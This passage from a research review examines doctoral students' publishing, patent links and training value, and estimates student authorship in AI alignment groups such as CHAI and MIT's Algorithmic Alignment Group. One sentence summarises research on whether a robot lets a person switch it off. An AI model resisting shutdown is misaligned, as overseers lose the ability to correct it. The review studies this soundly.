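The increase may have a simpler cause, which is that students published more papers. Students in the 2000 cohort published about two to four papers each, and those in the 2020 cohort published about four to six, or nine in Italy. The more papers a student has, the more likely it is that at least one will be linked to a patent. If each paper has a 30% chance, independently of the others, a student with two papers has a 51% chance of at least one link, and a student with five has an 83% chance. In this example, the share of linked graduates rises by about as much as in DOC-TRACK's data,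 although the papers are no more useful to inventors.

The average distance between graduates' closest papers and patents also increased after 2013, although incomplete data for recent years may partly explain this. Among graduates with any link to a patent, the share with a paper cited directly by a patent stayed about the same. A better test of DOC-TRACK's conclusion would measure the percentage of doctoral papers linked to patents rather than the percentage of graduates with at least one such paper.

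Indirect links to patents are also common in science generally. DOC-TRACK took its measure from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), who found that 80% of the Web of Science articles they studied were linked to a patent through some chain of citations. An indirect link is therefore not a sign of unusually useful research. The 80% figure is not directly comparable with DOC-TRACK's percentages, because it counts articles rather than graduates and allows much more time for links to form.

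Neither DOC-TRACK nor Chen and colleagues compared papers with doctoral student authors to similar papers without them. Their figures show that inventors cite a good deal of research that students took part in, but not whether inventors cite it more or less than other research. They also do not show how much the student contributed to the result that the patent cites.

### Patents by doctoral graduates

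DOC-TRACK separately counted patents that named doctoral graduates as inventors, by matching graduates' names to the inventors on applications to the European Patent Office. In most countries and years, fewer than 5% of graduates were inventors on an application filed during the doctoral period. Patents were therefore much more likely to cite doctoral students' papers than to name the students as inventors.

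More graduates became inventors later. Among those who completed their doctorates between 2000 and 2005, about 22% in France and 18% in Germany, not counting medicine, were inventors on at least one patent application filed during or after the doctorate. The share in the other countries ranged from 5% to 14% and was lowest in the United Kingdom. These figures are less certain than those for publications because patent records do not give each inventor a unique identifier. In DOC-TRACK's test, about one in eight matches its program accepted was wrong, and the program missed about one in six correct matches.

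In DOC-TRACK's data, engineering and the physical sciences had the highest shares of inventors among their graduates, and medicine had the lowest. But in Chen and colleagues' British data, medicine had the highest share of graduates whose doctoral papers were cited in patents. Companies may often use medical research to develop products, whereas engineers more often develop the products themselves.

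A patent that a graduate files years later may not use the research in the thesis. An engineer who invents a device at a company ten years after graduating may have relied on methods she learned during the doctorate, on skills she had before it, or on what she learned at the company. She appears in the patent record as an inventor in all three cases.

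## Does research done during a doctorate produce better researchers?

People who publish a lot as doctoral students also tend to publish a lot afterwards. Doing research as a student may have made them better researchers, or they may have been good at it from the start. The doctorate has training value only to the extent that it made them better researchers than they would have been anyway.

### Publishing, finishing and later papers

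Larivière checked which of the 6,596 doctoral students in Quebec's 2000–2002 cohorts had finished their doctorates by the end of 2007. In every group of fields, those who had finished had published more papers on average than those who had not.

He then looked at the 2,319 students who graduated in 2003 or 2004. Those who had published more before graduating generally published more afterwards. In health and the natural sciences, graduates who had published no papers as students had lower publication rates later. The pattern was less clear in the social sciences and humanities.

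Larivière describes the link with later papers as an obvious effect of students' integration into research, but in his conclusion he says he cannot tell which way the relationship runs. The conclusion is safer to rely on, since several other factors could produce both results.

One possible explanation is that graduates had more time to publish. The students who had not finished included people who had dropped out, some perhaps after only a year. Suppose two students each publish one paper every two years. If one leaves after two years and the other graduates after six, the graduate will have published three times as many papers, though both published at the same rate.

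The form of the thesis is another possible explanation. If a thesis has to consist of articles, students without articles can't graduate, so publishing and graduating will be correlated whatever the students learned. Larivière replies that the gap was just as large in the social sciences and humanities, where such theses are rare. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't address differences in ability, money or supervision. Students are more likely both to publish and to finish if they are able, if they have a scholarship and so don't need a part-time job, or if their supervisor has a well-run laboratory with projects to share.

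The count of later papers also has problems. Larivière could find these papers only if they had at least one Quebec address, so a graduate who took a postdoc in Boston would seem in his data to have stopped publishing unless a co-author was in Quebec. If the most productive students were the most likely to go abroad, the true link between early and later papers is stronger than the one he found. But some "later" papers are thesis chapters that took a long time to appear, as did most of the dissertation articles in the German social science sample described earlier. Larivière's data end in 2007, three to five years after these students graduated, so delayed chapters could make up a good part of what he counted.

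Publishing nothing as a student doesn't rule out publishing later. Larivière reviews a small study by Anwar (2004) of 54 people who earned doctorates in library and information science in the United States in 1995. Thirty published nothing during the doctorate, and about 18 of those published nothing from 1991 to 2000, so roughly 12 of the 30 began publishing within five years of graduating.

### What would separate training from selection

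Selection, in this context, means that the people who get a certain kind of training were already different from those who don't. Any gap between the two groups then has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the training + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose that graduates who published as students go on to write 2 papers a year and other graduates write 0.5, a gap of 1.5. If the first group would have written 1.2 papers a year without publishing as students, that early experience accounts for 0.8 of the gap and selection for the other 0.7. This split is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how much the first group would have written without the experience.

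Researchers can estimate the effect of doctoral research training if something other than ability decides who gets it. A lottery would be ideal, but universities don't allocate doctoral places that way. Researchers could instead compare applicants who narrowly won a place or a scholarship with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be nearly alike. They could also study an event that changed students' training for reasons unrelated to the students.

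The choice of comparison group matters as much as the method. To measure the value of doctoral training, a study must compare people who did a doctorate with people who didn't, and follow them for years after they graduate, wherever they work. A study can show that students learn more from a good supervisor than from a poor one without showing whether either student learned more than they would have in a company laboratory.

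### Grades, scholarships and the research environment

One way to deal with selection is to measure students' ability before they start. In *Do successful PhD outcomes reflect the research environment rather than academic ability?*, Belavy, Owen and colleagues (2020) used 324 applications for doctoral scholarships at the health faculty of Deakin University in Australia. Between 2010 and 2013, a panel had scored the applicants' academic merit and their proposed supervisors. Of the applicants, 198 enrolled, with or without a scholarship. In July 2018 the researchers counted these students' papers.

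| Comparison | Average papers per student | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship or no scholarship | 4.2 or 1.6 | Yes |
| Supervisor in a strategic research centre or elsewhere | 3.4 or 1.3 | Yes |
| Supervisors with the panel's top score or a lower one | 3.4 or 1.8 | Yes |
| Student had published before applying or had not | 3.4 or 2.6 | No |
| Top third of first-class honours or second-class honours | 3.2 or 3.1 | No |

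Belavy and colleagues conclude that once students meet the minimum standard for entry, further ability or research training does not affect the outcome of the doctorate. Their data don't support so firm a conclusion.

The university admitted only students who had done well in an earlier research project, so the comparison is between good students and very good ones. Grades would probably predict more if the university had also admitted weak students. The sample is also small. Students who had published before applying went on to write 0.8 more papers on average than the others, but given the spread of the data, the true difference could be from about 0.8 fewer to 2.4 more. A difference of 2.4 papers would be close to the gap between students with and without scholarships.

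The scholarship is partly a measure of ability. Academic merit made up 60% of the ranking score, and 79% of the students in the top quarter for merit received a scholarship, compared with 22% in the bottom quarter. When Belavy and colleagues included both merit and scholarships in the same analysis, only the scholarship remained important for the number of papers. The money may give students time to work. The panel may also have chosen students using knowledge about them that their grades did not reflect.

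Stronger students were also more likely to have supervisors with the top score. Of the 48 students in the top quarter for merit, 40 (83%) had such supervisors, compared with 87 of the other 150 (58%). Some of the apparent benefit of good supervision could therefore come from the students. The researchers also counted only papers that named both the student and the main supervisor, so papers a student published alone or with other colleagues did not count. This favours supervisors who put their names on a lot of papers.

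These applications could have allowed a better test. The share of students with a scholarship fell from 62% in the second quarter when ranked by merit to 20% in the third, so some students must have narrowly missed one. Comparing them with students who narrowly succeeded would partly separate the effects of money and ability. However, a single faculty has too few students near the cutoff to give a clear answer.

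### Do productive supervisors make productive students?

Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin (2022), in *What makes a productive Ph.D. student?*, studied a much larger sample: 77,143 people who completed doctorates in science, engineering, mathematics or medicine in France between 2000 and 2014. They linked these students to their supervisors and to the other students who had the same supervisor at the time. The students published an average of 2.37 papers during the doctorate. The researchers estimated how this number varied with each characteristic of a student's surroundings, holding the others they measured constant.

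| Difference in the student's surroundings | Difference in papers |
|---|---|
| Supervisor published 14 more papers in the five years before the student started | +0.39 |
| One more fellow student with the same supervisor | −0.12 |
| Supervisor had already seen more than seven students through, compared with none | −0.55 |
| Supervisor led a European grant | −0.19 |
| Thesis in medicine, biology or chemistry, compared with mathematics | +1.54 |

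Students whose supervisors had published fourteen more papers than average (one standard deviation) published about 16% more than average themselves. The field of the thesis made a far bigger difference.

Students of productive supervisors may publish more partly because a professor who publishes a great deal has more papers to put a student's name on. Supervisors co-authored about three-quarters of the students' papers. To check this explanation, Corsini and colleagues counted only papers whose abstracts resembled the student's thesis. The difference associated with a more productive supervisor fell to about 0.23 papers, but students averaged only 1.38 such papers, so the percentage difference was about the same as before. Side projects for the professor therefore don't seem to explain the link.

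Stronger students may end up with better supervisors, which would bias the results of Corsini and colleagues. They acknowledge that their method does not strictly allow a causal interpretation, but they expect the bias to be small because supervisors find it hard to judge a student's research ability at the start. They cite Belavy and colleagues in support, but in that study's Australian data, the students with the highest merit scores were also the most likely to have the best-rated supervisors.

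Corsini and colleagues also controlled for ability, measured by whether a student had appeared in the rankings of a mathematics contest at school. Their other estimates barely changed, but this control could hardly have changed them, because it identified only 138 of the 77,143 students and treated all the others as equally able. The records of the two French contests begin in 2001 and 2005, when many of the students had already left school.

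All the characteristics together, including field and year, accounted for 14% of the variation in students' papers. The rest must come from things the study did not measure, such as persistence, luck and choice of topic.

If the estimates are causal, French universities could raise students' output by requiring a stronger publication record from supervisors and limiting how many students each one takes, as Corsini and colleagues suggest. If instead able students choose productive supervisors, these rules would change who supervises each student without making any student a better researcher.

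In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) studied economics advisers and their doctoral students at eight highly selective American universities. They measured what students published after the doctorate, which is a closer measure of the value of their training than papers written during it. Students tended to publish more if their adviser was prolific and research-active, or if their research interests were close to their adviser's.

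Angrist and Diederichs then asked whether the same was true of whole universities. This helps show whether star advisers make their students more productive or merely attract the best ones. Suppose a department has one star adviser and one ordinary adviser, with ten students each. The star's students go on to write three papers each and the other adviser's students one each, for a total of 40. The department then replaces the ordinary adviser with a second star. If stars make their students more productive, the total should rise to 60. If the first star merely attracted the ten best students, the total should stay at 40, because the students are the same.

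At this level, the evidence that advisers matter was much weaker. Angrist and Diederichs take this as a sign that successful advisers attract students who are likely to succeed, but may not improve their chances. The evidence for a real effect was strongest for the adviser's own research output.

This is better evidence on selection than the French study's, but it has limits. With only eight universities, a moderate effect would be hard to distinguish from none. A university that hires better advisers may also attract better applicants, which would make advisers look more effective than they are. Nearly all the advisers at these universities are accomplished researchers, so the results are of little use for comparing good supervisors with bad ones.

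The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether students publish less when there are more of them. French students who shared a supervisor with many others published less, whereas in economics the total output of a university's students rose in proportion to their number, so output per student did not fall. Laboratory students may need more of a supervisor's time and equipment than economists do. Weaker French students may also have ended up in the larger groups.

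The best evidence that the training environment matters comes from Waldinger (2010), who studied mathematics departments in Germany in the 1930s, when the Nazi government expelled many professors. As Belavy and colleagues summarise his results, the quality of a department's professors affected both a student's chance of later becoming a full professor and the citations the student's work received over a whole career. The expulsions had nothing to do with students' abilities, so selection is a less likely explanation here than in France or Australia. But losing a well-known professor deprives a student of recommendations and contacts as well as teaching, so some students may have been skilled enough to become full professors but lacked the support.

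According to Corsini and colleagues, Broström (2019) found something similar in Sweden, where people who had trained in small teams under a professor with a solid academic record did better early in their careers. Corsini and colleagues object that graduates go on to very different jobs, which may account for part of the effect. A good supervisor can help a student's career by getting them a post at a strong university without making them a better researcher.

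### Writing papers with an adviser

None of this evidence directly tests whether publishing itself trains doctoral students to be researchers. The closest evidence is on students who write papers with their advisers, and its findings conflict.

Hilmer and Hilmer studied 1,888 people who earned economics doctorates from the top 30 American programmes in the early 1990s. Those who had published with their adviser were significantly more likely to publish early in their careers, even compared with graduates of similar programmes who had similar advisers and first jobs. Angrist and Diederichs, however, found that co-authorship had no effect.

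The samples differ, and co-authorship may matter less at eight elite universities, where students have other ways to get noticed. Advisers may also choose to write with their most promising students. Hilmer and Hilmer present co-authorship as a signal that could help departments decide whom to hire, and such a signal can be useful even if writing the paper taught the student nothing. If the joint paper counts among the early publications, part of the link between co-authorship and early publication is automatic.

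If co-authorship only identifies good students, a funder that presses every student to publish with a supervisor will get more papers, but the students will be no better at research afterwards.

### How many graduates keep publishing

DOC-TRACK found at least one publication, from during or after the doctorate, for 69.5% of graduates across its seven European countries. This is an upper limit on the share who keep publishing, because it includes everyone who published one paper as a student and then stopped. The limit ranges from 59% in Germany to 84% in France.

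In France, about 80% of graduates had published by the year after their defence, and only about 4% first published later. This pattern fits the idea that students acquire the habit of publishing during the doctorate, but it fits equally well with the idea that those who want an academic career start early because they need the papers.

DOC-TRACK also reports that graduates' average output was higher after the doctorate than during it in all seven countries. The average can rise even if most graduates stop publishing. If ten students publish three papers each during the doctorate, and afterwards six publish nothing and four publish 15 each, the average doubles from three to six.

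More direct figures exist for some smaller groups. According to CEPR's *Do superstar advisors create star students?*, an interview about Angrist and Diederichs's research, half of the economists from these elite programmes publish next to nothing in the six years after the doctorate, and only 10% publish more than a paper or two. Economics journals are slow and selective, so a laboratory scientist with the same record would look much less successful. Even so, the most selective programmes in the field chose these economists for their promise as researchers.

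Many of those who stop publishing still do research. Larivière cites a finding that only a third of Quebec's doctoral graduates join a university faculty. A chemist at a drug company may run experiments every day and publish none of them because the company wants to keep the results secret or patent them. DOC-TRACK attributes the low output of German and Austrian graduates to the larger share who do not pursue an academic career. Yet outside medicine, Germany had the second-highest share of graduates who became inventors, after France.

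Counting papers underrates some of the people who gained most from their training. A student who learns to design excellent experiments and takes that skill to industry looks the same in a publication database as one who gave up research. The same error affects comparisons between supervisors, since one whose students mostly go to companies will seem to train them badly.

### How much the doctorate adds

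It isn't possible to say what percentage of graduates' later success comes from prior ability. The Australian students with the best records went to the best-rated supervisors, so sorting certainly happens, and the results from economics suggest that it explains much of the advantage of having a prolific adviser. The weak results for grades are not good evidence against this, because examinations test how well people learn what is already known, and a student may be very good at that without much talent for finding new problems.

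The evidence from the German expulsions is the main reason to think that training has an effect of its own. It concerns the quality of professors, so it supports spending money on good supervision more than it supports having more students or more student papers. It would be a mistake to assume that training explains all of the gap between published and unpublished students in Quebec, or none of it.

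No one has yet measured the effect of doing a doctorate compared with not doing one. Everyone in the Quebec, French and economics samples enrolled in a doctorate, and Belavy and colleagues excluded applicants who did not. To estimate the effect, someone would have to follow both accepted and narrowly rejected applicants for about ten years, and judge their research in companies as well as in journals. Even then, many applicants rejected by one university would do a doctorate at another, so comparing them with accepted applicants would only show the difference between two programmes.

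Such a study is even harder because success is spread unevenly among graduates. If one graduate in ten does most of the later research, as the economics figures suggest, the training value of a whole programme depends largely on what the doctorate did for that one person. It may have been decisive, but the most able students are also the most likely to have become researchers without it.

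## How much alignment research do doctoral students write?

No one seems to have published a count of how many AI alignment papers have a doctoral student as an author or lead author. The large studies of student authorship cover whole countries or broad groups of fields, and none separates alignment from the rest of computer science. The closest evidence comes from surveys of machine-learning researchers, maps of AI safety research, and the web pages of university groups.

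### Students at machine-learning conferences

Technical alignment research is mostly a branch of machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data. Three of the field's most prestigious conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In August 2025 the organisers of that year's ICLR sent a questionnaire about peer review to everyone who had been an author, reviewer or organiser. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) report in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* that 2,385 people completed it. About 40% were doctoral students, 25% were professors and 20% worked in industry.

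This is a share of people, which can differ a good deal from a share of author places. Suppose a professor writes two papers with each of four students, and the student is first author each time. Students make up 80% of these five people and lead all eight papers, but they hold only half of the author places. The professors among the ICLR respondents have probably also written more papers each than the students, so the doctoral students' share of author places could be well below 40%, while their share of lead authors could be higher.

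Participation was also voluntary, so students may have been more or less willing than professors to answer questions about peer review. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), an earlier survey of researchers who work on language-processing software, had a similar result. Doctoral students were 33% of its respondents. Students at all levels were 35% of respondents but 53% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. This gap doesn't prove that the survey missed students, because it was aimed at people who had published recently, and many student members may not have.

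### Maps of AI safety research

Several projects have mapped research on AI safety, a wider field that includes alignment, but they differ greatly in what they include. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a program trained to recognise safety research under a very broad definition. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) took papers on safety and ethics from twelve conferences. *What holds AI safety together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used papers that social science doctoral students chose by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon.

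| Map | Papers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | about 45,000 | 2018–2023 |
| *Mind the Gap!* | 6,442 | 2020–2025 |
| *What holds AI safety together* | 200 | 2015–2025 |

The largest collection has 225 times as many papers as the smallest, so "the student share of AI safety papers" could refer to very different sets of papers. A canon probably favours well-known authors, which would lower the student share. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that brings in mentors from other institutions, had contributed to about 185 papers. He suspected that adding the work of MATS and similar programmes would bring the collection to 400–500 papers. Fellows are often early in their careers, so the larger collection might well have a higher student share.

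These maps mainly describe institutions, topics and co-author networks, but they also help show how much of the work comes from universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used fractional counting to divide safety and reliability papers between institutions. From January 2020 to March 2025, the universities it covers had 438 papers and the companies had 255, a 63% share for the universities.

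Combining this with the ICLR survey gives a very rough estimate of students' share of authorship. About half of the survey's academic respondents were doctoral students. If students also held half of the universities' 63% of author places, and none of the companies' share, they would hold about 32% of the total. Half is probably too high for universities, because professors tend to be on more papers than students. Zero is too low for companies, because some of their authors are student interns. The estimate makes it plausible that students do a substantial part of the work, but a count would be more reliable.

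### Why older figures are a poor guide

Larivière found that about 30% of Quebec's papers in the sciences had a doctoral student as an author, but he counted only journal articles. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so his method would miss much of their work. These conferences review full-length papers and, as Rao and colleagues note, usually rank at least as high as journals.

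The field has also changed quickly. ICLR accepted 1,575 papers in 2023 and 3,703 in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety has grown by 21% a year, a rate that doubles it in less than four years. Even a perfect count from 2020 could be badly out of date, depending on whether the newcomers were students or company employees.

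Affiliations also make doctoral students hard to count. At NeurIPS in 2020, 32% of papers had authors from both universities and industry, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). A doctoral student who does a summer internship at a company may list the company as their affiliation on the resulting paper. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies the first authors of joint papers by the affiliations in the conference PDFs. That works for studying institutions, but a count of students based on the same data would treat such an intern as an industry researcher. In the ICLR survey, where people could choose more than one affiliation, 82.8% chose academia and 22.7% chose industry, so at least 5.5% chose both.

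The university named on a paper can also be misleading. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists a Harvard doctoral student in applied physics who studies collective behaviour in ants, cells and centipedes. His fellowship project was on safety frameworks for future AI companies. If he published it under Harvard's name, a reader might credit the paper to an alignment group there, while a search limited to members of such groups would miss it.

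Some alignment research never goes through a conference. Researchers publish it as preprints (papers made public before or without peer review), forum posts or company reports. The student share may differ between these formats. For example, company reports might have few student authors, and a forum post might come from a student trying out an idea.

### Two university groups

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, lists its members by position in *Our People*. The table counts those under the main research headings and leaves out administrative staff, interns, alumni and outside affiliates.

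| Position | People |
|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 20 |
| Professors | 10 |
| Research fellows, mostly postdocs | 7 |
| Other researchers | 6 |
| Master's students | 1 |

Doctoral students are 20 of these 44 people, or 45%. Some entries are out of date. One student who started in 2022 is still listed as "a first year PhD student". Seven of the 20 began in 2019 or 2020, so some of them have probably graduated by now. If all seven had left and nobody else had changed, students would be 13 of 37 members, or 35%.

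Not everything these students write is about alignment. Several describe their interests as the theory of machine learning or the general principles of intelligence. Counting all their publications would therefore overstate CHAI's alignment output. It would also leave out work by CHAI's doctoral interns, who include students from Duke, McGill and the University of Southern California.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former CHAI student, heads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The number of doctoral students in the group is unclear because its website doesn't list members, but the site gives each paper's authors in order, so readers can look up who led the work.

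The group lists six papers for 2024. Stephen Casper was first author on three, and ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* describes him as a doctoral candidate at MIT under Hadfield-Menell. Rachel Ma was first author on another, and according to her website she has been a doctoral student in the group since September 2023. Doctoral students therefore led at least four of the six. Casper co-authored the other two, so all six had a doctoral student among the authors.

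On one of those two papers, Casper was listed last, where the head of the laboratory usually goes, and Hadfield-Menell was listed second to last, possibly because Casper had supervised the project. Counting only first authors would miss this kind of contribution.

The figures for 2025 are less certain. Casper led three of the eight papers and Ma led one. Ma was still a student, but the mentor list confirms Casper's status only for 2024. If he remained a student throughout 2025, students led at least four of the papers. If he finished before his first paper that year, the confirmed minimum is one. The four other first authors may also have been doctoral students, so the maximum is eight. Hadfield-Menell was last author on seven of the papers. The website lists six as preprints and one as a conference paper, though others may have appeared at conferences since.

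These two groups can't represent the whole field, because CHAI is unusually large and well known, and one very productive student accounts for much of the MIT group's output. The results also depend on what counts as an alignment group. *Our People*, from Stanford's AI safety centre, includes researchers who work on aircraft-style verification of autonomous systems, robot planning and the robustness of language models, and not all of this work would count as alignment under a narrow definition.

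Some papers also belong to more than one group. In 2023 Casper led a 32-author paper on the limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. Hadfield-Menell was the last author, and at least three other authors were doctoral students from CHAI. Adding up the two groups' totals would count this paper twice. CHAI's *Our Research* notes that many of its publications are collaborations with other groups, so the overlap could be large.

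### Student-led work after publication

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral research shows how later researchers can build on a student's work. According to CHAI's *Spotlights*, which describes him as a fourth-year doctoral student, he and his advisers formally described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. In this problem, a person and a robot work towards the person's goals, but only the person knows them. The robot has to learn the goals from what the person does, and the person can choose actions that teach it. In 2017 he and his advisers used a related model to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off, and showed that it is more likely to do so if it is uncertain about the value of different outcomes.

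Other students took up the idea. Jaime Fernández Fisac, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues used models of human behaviour from cognitive science to work on the 2016 problem. They modelled the person as someone who acts to teach, and the robot as a learner that allows for people not being perfectly rational. A later CHAI intern worked on cases in which the robot can see more of its surroundings than the person can. In 2025 Ma was first author and Hadfield-Menell last author of a paper on assistance games, the more general name for problems of this kind.

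Academics closely connected to the original authors have used the idea for nearly ten years. Their use is not evidence that an AI company has trained a product this way, or that an evaluator or standards body has adopted the idea.

Casper's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) has a more direct link to practice. It argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which lets auditors give an AI system inputs and see its outputs but not examine its internal workings. Casper was a doctoral student that year, so the paper was student-led, although it had 21 authors. Showing that it had an effect would require finding an auditor or regulator that changed its access requirements afterwards and cited the paper as a reason. A similar policy alone would be weak evidence, because others could have made the same argument.

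Citations are a poor substitute for this kind of tracing, and they can understate use. Sam Toyer, for example, was a doctoral student at CHAI from 2018 to 2024 and then joined OpenAI's model safety team. If a researcher in that position used a method from a thesis in an unpublished project, no citation would record it. A regulator might also read a paper before drafting a rule and not cite it.

Citations can also overstate use. ETO found that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but an author may cite a paper only as background. If Ma's paper cites the 2016 work, a count that excludes self-citations would miss a real use of that work, because Hadfield-Menell is an author of both papers. A count that includes the citation would overstate how widely the idea had spread, since Hadfield-Menell had brought it to his own student.

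### How to do a sound count

A count of student authorship in alignment would take a good deal of checking by hand, but the methods already exist.

1. **Choose the papers.** The conference papers in *Mind the Gap!* would be a good starting point, after removing those that concern ethics but not alignment. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also collected papers from a list of 35 laboratories and from individual authors, which would help to find preprints and company reports. Two people should judge separately whether each paper is about alignment, using a written definition, and the study should report how often they disagree. It should merge a preprint with its later conference version so that the same work doesn't count twice.

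2. **Draw a random sample.** With 600 papers, a lead-author share of about 40% would have a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. Looking up every author would be much more work, since the 200 papers in *What holds AI safety together* have 1,815 different authors. Researchers could check the first authors of all 600 papers and every author of a random 150. The margin for the presence share would then be about eight points. Forum posts need a separate sample, because otherwise the overall figure would depend on how many short posts the study happened to include.

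3. **Find out who was a student.** *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) looked for doctoral study in researchers' profiles on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review. It then turned to ORCID, a register of researchers, and finally to thesis records in DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Of the 1,228 students in one of its groups, 1,010 came from OpenReview. People who publish only on forums are less likely to have a profile there, so the study would also need to check personal websites. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) has instructions for this: search for the person's name and field, compare the publications on the website with the paper, and record "Unknown" if no page turns up.

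4. **Date each person's status.** The best date to use is the paper's first public version. If a student posts a preprint in March, graduates in May and presents the paper in December, the work belongs to the doctorate. The researchers should then repeat the calculation with an extra year after graduation, as Larivière allowed in Quebec, to see how much the result changes. They should record affiliation separately, so that a student on a company internship or an outside fellowship still counts as a student.

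5. **Report all three shares.** The presence share, author share and lead-author share should each cover doctoral students only, with separate figures for master's students and undergraduates. If a student and a postdoc are joint first authors, each should receive half of the credit for leading the paper. Papers with alphabetical author lists should stay out of the lead-author share.

6. **Show what is unknown.** Suppose that doctoral students led 45 of 100 papers, other people led 40, and the first author's status is unclear for 15. The study should give a range of 45% to 60%. Leaving out the unclear cases would give 53%, which is right only if students are as common among them as among the rest.

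7. **Compare alignment with machine learning in general.** The same procedure should cover a random sample of other papers from the same conferences and years. A lead-author share of 50% in alignment would mean one thing if the figure for other machine-learning papers were 30%, and something quite different if it were also 50%.

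## Should student research in alignment groups count mainly as output or mainly as training?

Doctoral students led at least four of the six papers that MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group lists for 2024. That might be enough reason for a funder who wants more alignment papers to pay for students, but one who wants more alignment researchers would ask what the students learned and whether they will still be working on alignment in ten years. The two funders might support the same group, but they would want it to choose different students and projects, and they would judge it at different times.

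### The case for output

One view is that student research matters mainly for its findings. This view assumes that students do much of the work in academic alignment groups and that the field needs results soon. If both are true, a useful paper in 2027 is worth more than the prospect of better papers in the 2030s.

The evidence that students do much of the work is thin, since it comes mainly from two groups. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, made a much broader estimate, which covers academics in general. He started with the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who, by his estimate, were working on AI. He then multiplied this number by the share of their work that would help to control very advanced AI:

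relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of C that also makes current systems safer. S is the share that deals directly with the safety of current systems, and SL is the part of S that would also help with far more advanced systems.

With invented values of 80% for C, 5% for CS, 5% for S and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.9%, or 810 of 90,000 researchers. Leech also assumed that such work was 80% less effective than work that sets out to align advanced AI, so the 810 would contribute as much as 162 researchers working directly on alignment. He had little confidence in the exact numbers, but concluded that academia's contribution was at least comparable to that of effective altruism, a charitable movement that supports a good deal of alignment research.

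Leech counted only output, leaving out training and academics' influence on policy to keep his estimate low. He also listed senior researchers who can guide junior ones among academia's strengths, and disclosed that he was a doctoral student.

In the comments, a reader called Buck objected that alignment probably needs people's full attention, so researchers with other goals will seldom help with its core problems. This is a good reason to doubt Leech's total, but it applies less to groups such as CHAI, where most members set out to work on alignment.

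People disagree more about how urgent the results are. One reader of *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, a post by the alignment researcher Adam Gleave, pointed out that someone who expects transformative AI within ten years should allow for it arriving as soon as next year. Research that starts after a five-year doctorate would then be too late. Another reader replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every future. If a doctorate triples research quality, five years of better work are worth more than ten years of ordinary work (5 × 3 = 15, against 10 × 1 = 10). On these assumptions, the doctorate is worthwhile if it more than doubles the quality.

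That calculation treats the doctorate as five years without useful research. A third reader noted that students spend most of their time on research and could do AI safety work from the start, as Stephen Casper did at MIT. The need for quick results is therefore a much stronger argument against doctorates on unrelated topics than against doctorates in alignment groups.

### The case for training

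Gleave (2024), who did his own doctorate at Berkeley and founded the alignment non-profit FAR.AI, gives the fullest argument for valuing the doctorate as training:

1. Alignment is short of research leads, people who can devise a research programme, judge which ideas are worth pursuing and supervise others.
2. These skills take about five years to learn, and people learn them by trying out ideas.
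3. A doctorate is usually the best way to learn them.
4. Graduates will have enough time to use them.

On this view, a student's early papers matter less than the research the graduate will lead later. Gleave tells new students that it is fine to begin with other people's ideas and with projects unrelated to safety. A funder who counted only alignment output would give those unrelated projects no credit.

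Gleave's main reason for preferring a doctorate is the speed of feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced adviser can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student working alone might test ten ideas in five years, while one who discusses a new idea with an adviser every week could get an opinion on about 250. An opinion is less useful than a result, and its value depends on the adviser. He thinks a research engineer at a good company learns faster than a doctoral student how to run experiments, but gets less practice in choosing them.

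A reader objected that many doctorates teach bad methods, encourage obscure writing and sometimes give students a motive for fraud. A respondent said that students should choose their advisers carefully, and that even a mediocre programme teaches habits that much AI safety research lacks, such as comparing a new method with a simple baseline and repeating an experiment to see how much the result varies. The respondent conceded that admissions might account for much of graduates' later success. The studies of supervisors and grades described earlier don't rule this out either.

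Gleave thinks a doctorate teaches people to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety, except in programmes where other students or academics care about alignment. His argument for doctorates as training is therefore stronger for academic alignment groups than for machine-learning doctorates in general.

Open Philanthropy gave similar reasons for its grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI in 2016. It expected the centre to help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps devote their careers to it, and to establish the subject within machine learning. It also hoped that people already in the field would have more time for safety research and do it better, but most of its case was about building the field.

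A doctorate can add training value by making people better researchers or by drawing them into a field. Suppose a graduate would have written two good papers a year on online advertising without CHAI, but writes two equally good ones on alignment instead. Alignment gains two papers a year even though the doctorate has not made the graduate more productive.

### The case for valuing both separately

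Other grants were meant to support both research and training. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $1,450,016 for a four-year project led by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, with help from four graduate students. The project's aims included building a pipeline of young researchers and making progress on technical problems. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years. The stated purpose was to expand the centre's research and student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

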